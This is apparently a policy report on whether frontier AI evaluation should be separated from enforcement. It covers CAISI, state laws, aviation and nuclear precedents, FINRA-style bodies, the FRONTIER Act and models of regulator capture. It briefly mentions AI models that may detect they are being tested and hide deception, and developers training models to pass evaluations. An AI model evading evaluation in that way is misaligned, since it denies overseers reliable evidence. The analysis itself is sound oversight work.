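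Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes 30 days and the deadline is 45 days. If four developers submit models on the same day, the teams would finish two evaluations on day 30 and the other two on day 60. The second pair of models could go on sale on day 45 with their tests half done. Releases do bunch together. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September. A developer that expected a bad report would also have a reason to submit its model during a rush.

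Four teams would solve the problem in this example, but some would sit idle in quieter months, and Congress may not want to pay for them. Khan suggests either matching the budget to the workload or giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. An extra 15 days would be enough here. A draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, but Khan thinks funding is less of a constraint than hiring experts whom industry pays more and building classified computing facilities.

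Khan also points out that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests. If developers help write the benchmark for AI that improves itself, they help decide what counts as dangerous, and separating the evaluator from the enforcer later would not undo that. But Khan accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason to deny CAISI a veto, since the plan avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its release. Congress could keep that advantage and still have a way to stop a dangerous model by letting a different agency delay a release based on CAISI's report. That agency would face the same capacity problem, because it could not act until CAISI finished its report.

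### How California and New York divide the work

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general enforces these duties and can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own safety framework, but a dangerous test result is not a violation.

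The office receives reports but does not test models, so the law separates enforcement from the collection of reports more than from measurement. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The attorney general would probably learn of less obvious breaches only if an employee reported them, and the law protects employees who do.

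The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) is more favourable. It defends the basic arrangement, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong and late ones may be useless, and the report presents SB 53 as valuable mainly for collecting evidence for better laws. But it also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, California relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. Private auditors may provide some of the missing verification.

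New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to oversee large developers and report on them each year. This office should build more expertise than an emergency agency can, although it doesn't have to test models either. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this.

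Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have classified systems and more resources. This makes sense as a way to avoid fifty competing tests, but it would currently leave state attorneys general relying on a federal evaluator that isn't publishing its results.

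### Air accidents: one agency recommends, another decides

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to require them. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies freely. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then publicly grades the response as acceptable or unacceptable.

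The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations to regulators, companies and others since 1967, and says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. That is a strong record for an agency that can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. The adoption rate may make the record look a little better than it is, because the NTSB grades the responses itself and counts a cheap change to a manual the same as an expensive change to an aircraft.

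The FAA's refusal to follow NTSB recommendations has sometimes been disastrous. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, the NTSB recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in holds of that type. The FAA declined because of the cost. In May 1996, a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board. The FAA required the equipment in 1998.

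In another case, the NTSB wanted children under two to have their own restraints on aircraft instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The NTSB was right about the danger in the cabin, but the FAA had a good reason to decide against the change in 2005. The cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, which is far more dangerous than flying. An AI enforcer could similarly accept that a model is dangerous and still allow its release, for example because defenders need it to fix software that attackers can already break into.

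Even a recommendation that the FAA accepts can take years to become a rule. The NTSB recommended reducing the flammable vapour in fuel tanks in December 1996, five months after TWA Flight 800 exploded, and the FAA issued its final rule in July 2008. In AI, even the 90 days allowed for a reply to a recommendation would be too long, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. An AI enforcer may also find warnings easier to dismiss, because they would usually rest on an evaluator's prediction rather than on a crash, as the NTSB's usually do.

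### Nuclear safeguards and the Iran case

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its inspectors gather the evidence and its director general reports it. A Board of Governors from 35 states decides whether a country has complied, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. The Iran case shows how long that sequence can take:

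| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2003 | Director general | Reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities |
| 10 November 2003 | Director general | Detailed breaches going back 18 years, including secret enrichment experiments |
| 26 November 2003 | Board | Strongly deplored the breaches but made no finding of non-compliance |
| 24 September 2005 | Board | Found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions |
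| 4 February 2006 | Board | Voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council |
| 31 July 2006 | Security Council | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment by 31 August |
| 23 December 2006 | Security Council | Imposed its first sanctions |

The Board based its 2005 finding on breaches described in the report of November 2003, more than 22 months earlier. The first sanctions came another 15 months after the finding. Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003 and feared that a referral would end the arrangement. The Board made its finding only after Iran had resumed part of the suspended work in August 2005.

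The European governments had some reason to worry. After the vote in February 2006, Iran stopped allowing the additional inspections it had accepted voluntarily, so the IAEA learned less about its programme. An AI enforcer that depended on a developer's cooperation could likewise have to choose between acting on a report and keeping access to the developer's next model.

Sam Altman has used the IAEA as a model for AI oversight since at least 2023. In May of that year, he and two colleagues at OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects and restrict how companies deployed them. That authority would have been closer to a combined body than to the IAEA, which can't impose such restrictions itself.

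Altman's 2026 proposal, which Lehane quotes, is for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". It partly resembles the IAEA's founding bargain, in which states that accept inspections can get help with civil nuclear power. The forum's main sanction would presumably be loss of access to the technology. If American officials decided who had broken the rules, other countries might well suspect commercial or diplomatic motives. The hardest case would be a dangerous model from an American company, because the US would both lead the forum and have the most to lose from a sanction.

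### Reports that enforcers cannot use

The IAEA's report of November 2003 also caused an argument about wording by stating that there was so far no evidence linking Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme. John Bolton, then a senior American diplomat, called this impossible to believe. Inspectors can write "no evidence" after a thorough search or after one that could never have found much. AI evaluators have the same difficulty when they report no sign of deception in a model that often suspects it is being tested.

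An enforcer with lawyers but no evaluators could easily misread such a sentence. For Heron, a state attorney general would also need to know which dangers the test could not have detected, and would need someone on staff who could understand the answer.

Secrecy can make this worse. Khan warns that AI evaluations still lack workable clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using classified intelligence. An enforcer might receive a conclusion from classified tests without permission to see them, and would then struggle to defend its decision in court.

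### When the evaluator loses access

An evaluator that relies on voluntary access may never get the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Anthropic told the institute that nobody outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

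The British government announced in October that it had secured access to the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* credits lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI could do little except ask developers for access to their models. An evaluator in that position has a reason to soften its reports, although there is no evidence that AISI has done so. Parliament could give AISI a right to test any frontier model on sale in Britain and let another authority penalise developers that refuse. AISI would then have secure access to those models without becoming an enforcer. Developers might respond by releasing some models in Britain late or not at all.

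### What the measurer gains by having no power to punish

The best evidence that people are more open with a body that can't punish them also comes from aviation. In 1975, the FAA set up a programme for pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, and it removes names before sharing them. It has since received more than two million reports. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, so separation only partly explains why pilots report.

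AI developers have been fairly open with evaluators that have no power over them. They give CAISI models with the safeguards removed, and according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and other companies have pressed officials to preserve CAISI's role. But they might become less open if every CAISI report went to an agency that could ban the model. Aviation law deals with a similar problem by keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. An AI law could let the enforcer use formal test results but not what engineers told the evaluators in confidence, such as a near miss during training.

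A measurer with no power to act may also find it easier to report that nothing is wrong. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and an American-led search eventually confirmed the inspectors' finding. This strengthened the IAEA's scientific reputation, but the finding had not changed the decision to invade, which shows that governments can ignore reassuring measurements as well as alarming ones.

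Separation can also let the public see when the enforcer fails to act on a warning. After the ValuJet crash, anyone could read the NTSB's 1988 warning and the FAA's reasons for rejecting it. In a combined body, the same warning might have been an internal email. This benefit depends on publishing the findings, which the United States has stopped doing. If CAISI found this winter that Heron was dangerous and nobody acted, the public would have no way of knowing. Congress could require CAISI to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation.

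## Private evaluators under a public enforcer

Private organisations already carry out some of the most demanding tests of frontier models. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Apollo Research's tests of Astra both depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because no law gave either organisation a right to see the models. Several proposals would formalise this practice in law, with a government approving the evaluators and keeping the power to impose sanctions.

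These proposals mean very different things by "independent." If Larkfield picks its evaluator, pays it and decides what it can see, the evaluator has good reason to keep Larkfield happy. That reason is much weaker if a regulator assigns the evaluator, a common fund pays it and the law guarantees access. It also matters who makes the finding and who imposes the sanction, because a private evaluator can end up doing either in practice.

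### How FINRA works

FINRA, the model for two of the proposals, is a private non-profit corporation that oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, most of which need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its examiners inspect the firms and its lawyers bring charges. A panel, usually made up of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the securities industry, then decides the case. The losing side can appeal to a second FINRA body, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm.

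FINRA is therefore a combined body, though a private one. An exact copy of FINRA for AI would write the biology exam, test Heron, find that the model had crossed the threshold, fine Larkfield and hear Larkfield's first appeal. A public agency would approve the rules and review the outcome.

The courts might not let such a copy block a model on its own. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use without supervision. Blocking Heron from the American market would hurt Larkfield about as much as expulsion hurts a broker, so a public agency would probably have to review that decision before it took effect.

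### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

Hassabis proposes a standards body with FINRA's funding model and federal supervision, but says little about discipline. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would write its first tests with the frontier companies, then develop its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

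At first, companies would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight models, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger seemed serious enough.

Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the tests had proved reliable, or who would punish a company that released a model without passing. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a precise roadmap from the voluntary phase to the mandatory phase. Without a roadmap, the companies that pay for most of the testing would have a reason to keep saying that the tests aren't ready. Hassabis also expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which would encourage companies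 to let their models score well on the qualifying benchmarks, but this incentive would weaken once a high score also led to a compulsory test.

The Treasury-backed plan is vaguer. Eastland and Cook, reporting for Bloomberg in July, described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and give Wall Street and the AI companies a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks worried about cyberattacks, and AI companies worried about what they saw as inconsistent government interventions. It was unclear which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

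The SEC knows a lot about fraud and disclosure but very little about viruses. Kahn describes it as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, which may explain the choice. But Congress has set up similar arrangements elsewhere. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, oversees a private body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the electricity grid. Congress could put an AI body under an agency with more relevant expertise.

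### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic proposes that each large developer start working with at least one qualified evaluator within six months of a law passing. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. The developer could protect trade secrets but could not otherwise stop the evaluator from publishing criticism.

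A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, penalties would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. Amodei's essay with the aviation comparison divides the work similarly.

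The framework also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One of them, "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, which would in effect let a private evaluator veto sanctions. If Larkfield's evaluator concluded that Heron's filter was good enough, government scientists who thought the filter was useless could do nothing unless they could show that the evaluator was biased, unqualified or rushed.

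The choice of evaluator would then matter a great deal. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. A legislature could adopt some of these options without the others. If it adopted cabined discretion but not random assignment, Larkfield could choose the firm whose approval would protect it from the agency.

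### Ball's opt-in certificates

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight. The government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. As a reward, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Liccardo's later plan offers a similar reward but leaves certification to CAISI.

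Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wants competing bodies to try different methods. These bodies would certify whole companies, because developers update models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. They could also help companies share safety information, which might break antitrust law if rivals did it directly.

A developer gets the same legal protection from a lenient certifier as from a strict one, so it has a financial reason to choose the lenient one. Suppose a developer called Larkfield expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $200 million a year, and either certificate would protect it from those costs. A strict certifier would require $150 million of new safeguards and a lenient one $20 million. Larkfield would save a net $50 million with the strict certificate and $180 million with the lenient one.

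Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, including government oversight of the private bodies. But officials would have to distinguish a lenient certifier from one that had found a cheaper way to make models safe. To do that, they would need much of the technical skill the plan was supposed to leave to the private bodies. The government also couldn't use this scheme to stop a dangerous model from a developer that never opted in.

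### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The FRONTIER Act would require private evaluation of the largest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies its strictest rules to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending during the previous three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

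An evaluator seeking a licence would have to submit its proposed methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Developers would have to give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The evaluator would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information undermined an earlier favourable report.

If Larkfield were large enough to qualify, a report that Heron's filter was too weak would lead to the following steps:

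| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The evaluator sends its report and recommended corrections to Larkfield and the Commerce Department simultaneously |
| By day 14 | Larkfield tells the evaluator which corrections it has made or plans to make |
| Within 7 more days | The evaluator gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
| By day 30 | Larkfield sends the department a summary of the findings and the evaluator's opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

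The July text provides no way to make Larkfield fix the filter after that, unless the danger becomes an emergency. Larkfield could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a report, but not for ignoring a recommendation. It also wouldn't have to wait for the evaluator's next report before releasing a new model.

If the evaluator concluded that Heron posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order restricting the model for up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day final order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders.

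Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. Ball held a fellowship at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, and the bill, like the proposal, relies on competing licensed bodies. But the bill makes using them compulsory for the largest developers, and it shields the evaluators, rather than those developers, from lawsuits.

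### The judgment the bill leaves to evaluators

Under the July text, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluator has to assess whether the developer meets this standard, which requires much more than a test score.

Suppose Heron would bring benefits worth $20 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion and Heron passes, but if the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $25 billion and Heron fails. Two careful evaluators could easily disagree by that much. They could also disagree about whether commercial benefits should be weighed against deaths at all. Congress could reduce this problem by having a public agency set the acceptable level of risk, leaving the evaluators to estimate whether a model exceeded it.

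The bill makes licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. There is a reasonable case for this, because few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main check on careless evaluators.

The Commerce Department could revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The department could not wait for a catastrophe to find this out, because an evaluator that approved five models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, would have about an 86% chance of going three years without one. The department would therefore have to repeat some of the evaluators' work. The bill lets it order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, though it would need enough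 skilled staff to know when to order them.

### What Trahan changed in November

Trahan's November outline would have the government assign evaluators to developers. It would also let federal officials order a company to correct a weakness, which addresses Fathom's main criticism. A new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. The outline keeps the July bill's guarantee of access and its requirement that evaluators recommend corrections.

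If the evaluator thought Heron's filter was too weak, Larkfield could no longer ignore the recommendation and wait to see whether the danger became imminent. Larkfield also couldn't hire a more sympathetic evaluator for the next report. Private firms would still measure the risk, but public officials would choose them and decide what to do about their reports.

By 29 November, Trahan had published a section-by-section summary of the revised bill but not its full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The wording will matter, particularly on how officials assign evaluators and what evidence they need to issue a corrective order. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, since unfinished bills lapse at the end of each Congress.

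### State laws and voluntary promises

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. California has two related laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits, much as Ball proposed. The original version of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

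The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits. That would probably have blocked the Illinois requirement. Rules for auditors might have survived, because the ban covered only duties on developers. Trahan's November outline would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers external auditors, as well as internal controls and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The companies will hire the auditors a month before their own minimum internal standards are due, so the auditors may start work before the standards they will audit against are finished.

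Amodei also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how a company uses a model internally, which matters because some of the year's most serious incidents involved unreleased models. But the company can withdraw its invitation, and evaluators who work alongside its staff every day may start to see things the company's way. A 2009 review of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks they supervised.

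The main schemes answer the five questions in these ways:

| Scheme | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who guarantees access | Who makes the finding | Who sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body tests models itself, with federal help | Mostly industry | Nobody at first, later a condition of market entry | The body | Nobody at first, later undecided |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, or an agency by random assignment | The developer, a common fund or government | The law | An agency, perhaps relying on the evaluator's view | An agency or a court |
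| Ball's certificates | The developer, from an approved list | Presumably the developer | The developer, by opting in | The private certifier | The certifier can presumably withdraw the certificate |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer in July, the government in November | The developer in July | The law | The evaluator reports weaknesses and Commerce decides on restrictions | Courts impose fines and Commerce issues orders |
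| White House accord | The company | The company | The company | The auditor reports | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Not settled | The company | The evaluator reports | Nobody |

### When companies pay the people who judge them

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding for AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and could choose whichever agency offered the best rating. The ratings had legal consequences because banking regulations required less capital for highly rated securities. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the federal commission that investigated the crisis.

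An AI developer could shop for evaluators in the same way. Suppose the threshold is 60, and three evaluators would score Heron at 58, 62 and 66 because they treat refusals differently. A developer that knew their habits would hire the first. Random assignment would cut its chance of a favourable score to one in three. It would also give the evaluators less reason to be lenient, since leniency would no longer bring them customers.

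The FRONTIER Act's defenders can reply that rating agencies faced much weaker checks. Under the July bill, the government would get each report at the same time as the developer and could order another assessment. That would help if an evaluator drew a strange conclusion from good evidence, but it would help less if the evaluator had quietly chosen easier tests, because the report might look normal to officials.

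Random assignment and common funding address the incentive more directly. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives some reason to think they can work, but the obstacle may be political. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice.

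The question of who assigns evaluators also complicates the argument for a competitive market. Evaluators compete partly on price and leniency if developers choose them, but if officials assign work at random, a better evaluator gets no more business than a worse one. Anthropic's suggestion that officials assign only highly rated evaluators could solve this, provided evaluators earn high ratings by finding real problems. An agency could test evaluators by giving them a model with a known weakness and seeing which of them find it.

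Nguyen and colleagues instead propose separating three functions and their funding from the start. A body with no money from AI companies would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be separate from both. For Heron, a neutrally funded body would set the threshold of 60, the industry would build the testing platform, and an evaluator with no stake in either would run the exam.

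This would stop developers from paying for the standard they have to meet, but companies that paid for a shared harness could still affect the results without changing the specifications. The choice of harness made a large difference to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. The specifications would therefore need to fix the important harness settings as well as the tasks and the threshold.

### Capture by a handful of companies

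FINRA's critics accuse it of going easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but used it on none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which isn't neutral because it advises securities litigation firms, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

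An AI version of FINRA would find it harder to stay independent because it would depend on far fewer companies. FINRA can offend one of its 3,200 or so members without much risk to its budget. If six AI companies paid equal shares, each would supply about 17% of the money, so a threat by one of them to withhold payment or support a rival body would be serious. Congress could make the payments compulsory and set them by formula. For example, a levy of 0.1% on combined annual revenue of $150 billion would raise $150 million a year, more than the $100 million that Sexton wants for CAISI.

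FINRA also requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change and the board gradually loses its focus on the public. This seems particularly likely in AI, where many of the people who understand the tests have worked for the companies or may want to. The field is small. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, one author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI.

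A cooling-off period, during which evaluators may not take jobs at companies they have tested, would reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer. It would also make recruitment harder in a field that already lacks qualified people. Private evaluators could partly offset this by paying more, an advantage they have over government agencies with fixed salary scales.

### National-security findings in private hands

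Unlike most brokers' accounts, a frontier evaluation might contain information that a foreign army would want, such as an unknown flaw in software that runs power stations or a step that makes a pathogen easier to produce. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of it to protect these secrets, it could become an extension of them without the oversight they usually face. If officials kept it away from sensitive work, the United States might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

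Private companies can handle secrets, as American defence contractors do under government security rules. Anthropic would require evaluators to protect their access to models in proportion to the potential damage. Hassabis would bring in the national laboratories for the most sensitive tests, which would leave the rest to private evaluators. An evaluator that tested only Heron's ordinary safeguards might never need to see a classified benchmark.

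This division would make the whole risk harder to judge. The private evaluator might know that users could get past Heron's filter in an hour, while a government laboratory knew what they could do after that. Someone with clearance would have to combine the two results before making a finding. If every evaluator needed its own classified facilities and cleared staff, fewer firms could enter, and the market would lose much of the competition that Ball and Fathom want.

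## Whether a stake in the sanction distorts the measurement

A private evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to report favorable results, and a public authority can have one too. If the authority reports that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to spend years in court against a very rich company, which it can avoid by never finding a crossing. Economists have studied this problem in theory for decades, mostly for utilities and banks. A few field studies show how people behave when the number they record leads to a punishment.

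### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a combined body tests Heron and puts the probability of a crossing at 0.3. The body values acting on a true crossing at 10. Acting costs it 4 in staff time, legal fees and political trouble, whether or not Heron really has crossed. If p is the probability of a crossing, the body expects to gain

10p − 4

from acting and nothing from keeping quiet, so it reports a crossing only when p is above 0.4. At 0.3 it would expect to lose 1 by acting. It files the result away, and the public hears nothing.

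Now suppose a separate measurer runs the same test and publishes the figure of 0.3. The enforcer has the same preferences as the combined body, but ignoring a published warning costs it 2 in criticism from journalists and legislators. It therefore acts when

10p − 4 > −2,

which means when p is above 0.2. At 0.3 it expects to lose 1 by acting and 2 by doing nothing, so it acts.

This result assumes that the separate measurer is as skilled as the combined body's own evaluators, has the same access to Heron, and does not care whether the enforcer acts. It also assumes that the measurer publishes what it finds and that people notice when the enforcer does nothing. Finally, it assumes that sanctions hurt the enforcer, which is probably the safest of these assumptions. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015) likewise argues that a sanction hurts the regulator as well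 as the bank, so in a crisis the regulator may decline to enforce its own rules.

The gain disappears if someone can pressure the measurer. For example, if the ministry that funds it persuades it to publish 0.15 instead of 0.3, the enforcer sees a number below 0.2 and does nothing. The gain also disappears if the result stays secret, because the enforcer faces no penalty for ignoring a secret warning and goes back to acting only above 0.4. If the warning has a probability q of leaking to the public, the expected penalty for ignoring it is 2q, and the enforcer acts when p is above 0.4 − 0.2q. At 0.3, it acts only if the chance of a leak is above one half. The United States has been close to having secret results since June, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

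Much of the effect in this example comes from publication. If the law required the combined body to publish its estimate, that body would face the same criticism for inaction, and it would also act above 0.2 if it published an honest number. But it would have a reason to publish a dishonest one, since publishing 0.15 would let it avoid both the fight and the criticism. Separation helps by having someone without that reason produce the estimate.

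In the example, whether acting at 0.3 is right depends on how much of the loss of 4 from a delay falls on the public. If the public bears all of it, acting at 0.3 does more harm than good on average, and pressure from the published warning has led the enforcer to make a mistake. If most of the 4 is the agency's own trouble and the public loses only 1, the public would want action whenever p is above 0.1. An agency can also have the opposite bias. If a crackdown brought it publicity worth 3, its net loss from acting would fall to 1, and it would report crossings that a neutral measurer would call unlikely.

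### Two monitors are harder to buy than one

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody tries to buy the measurer's silence. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that when the regulated company can do so, splitting the job of watching it between several regulators can protect against capture. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) gives a closely related model in simpler notation, in which a monopoly knows its own costs and the government doesn't. A monopoly with low costs earns extra money by passing itself off as one with high costs, unless a regulator finds and reports proof that its costs are low.

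The same reasoning applies to a developer with a dangerous model. Suppose Heron has crossed the threshold and Larkfield gains R if nobody proves it. An official who finds proof could hide it in return for a favour, such as a well-paid job later. Secret favours are awkward to arrange, so the favour is worth only kR to the official, where k is between 0 and 1. To keep the official honest, the government has to make reporting the proof worth at least as much as hiding it.

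Two tests could each reveal the crossing. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both do, p₁₂ the probability that only the first does, and p₂₁ the probability that only the second does. If one official runs both tests, the government has to outbid Larkfield whenever either test finds something, at an expected cost of

(p₁₁ + p₁₂ + p₂₁) × kR.

If two officials run one test each, an official who has found proof doesn't know whether the other has found it too. If the other one has, hiding the proof achieves nothing, because Larkfield is caught anyway and has no reason to pay. The official can collect the favour only when the other test found nothing, so the expected cost falls to

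(p₁₂ + p₂₁) × kR.

Suppose R is $100 million, k is 0.5, and each test independently has a 60% chance of revealing the crossing. Then p₁₁ is 0.36, while p₁₂ and p₂₁ are each 0.24. Keeping a single official honest costs $42 million on average, and keeping two honest costs $24 million in total. Governments rarely pay rewards like these, but professional pride, the fear of prosecution and a decent salary also keep officials honest, and these incentives have less temptation to outweigh when two officials are watching.

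Laffont assumes that each official must decide whether to hide the proof before learning what the other found. If the two can coordinate, Laffont calculates, the saving disappears. Laffont considers this the main weakness of arguments for separate regulators, since most of them assume that the regulators won't collude. The government also has to pay for a second regulator.

Both regulators in this model watch the company, so the model supports having two independent evaluators, but it doesn't directly support giving measurement to one body and sanctions to another. If CAISI alone tests Heron and a second agency acts on the report, Larkfield still has only one evaluator to win over. A combined body that had to accept test results from a private evaluator as well as its own staff would get more of the benefit of a second evaluator.

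It is hard to choose how similar the two tests should be. If they always find the same proof, p₁₂ and p₂₁ are zero, any cover-up by one official fails, and the temptation disappears. But identical tests also miss the same dangers. Different tests would find more, but there would be more cases where one evaluator has proof that the other lacks.

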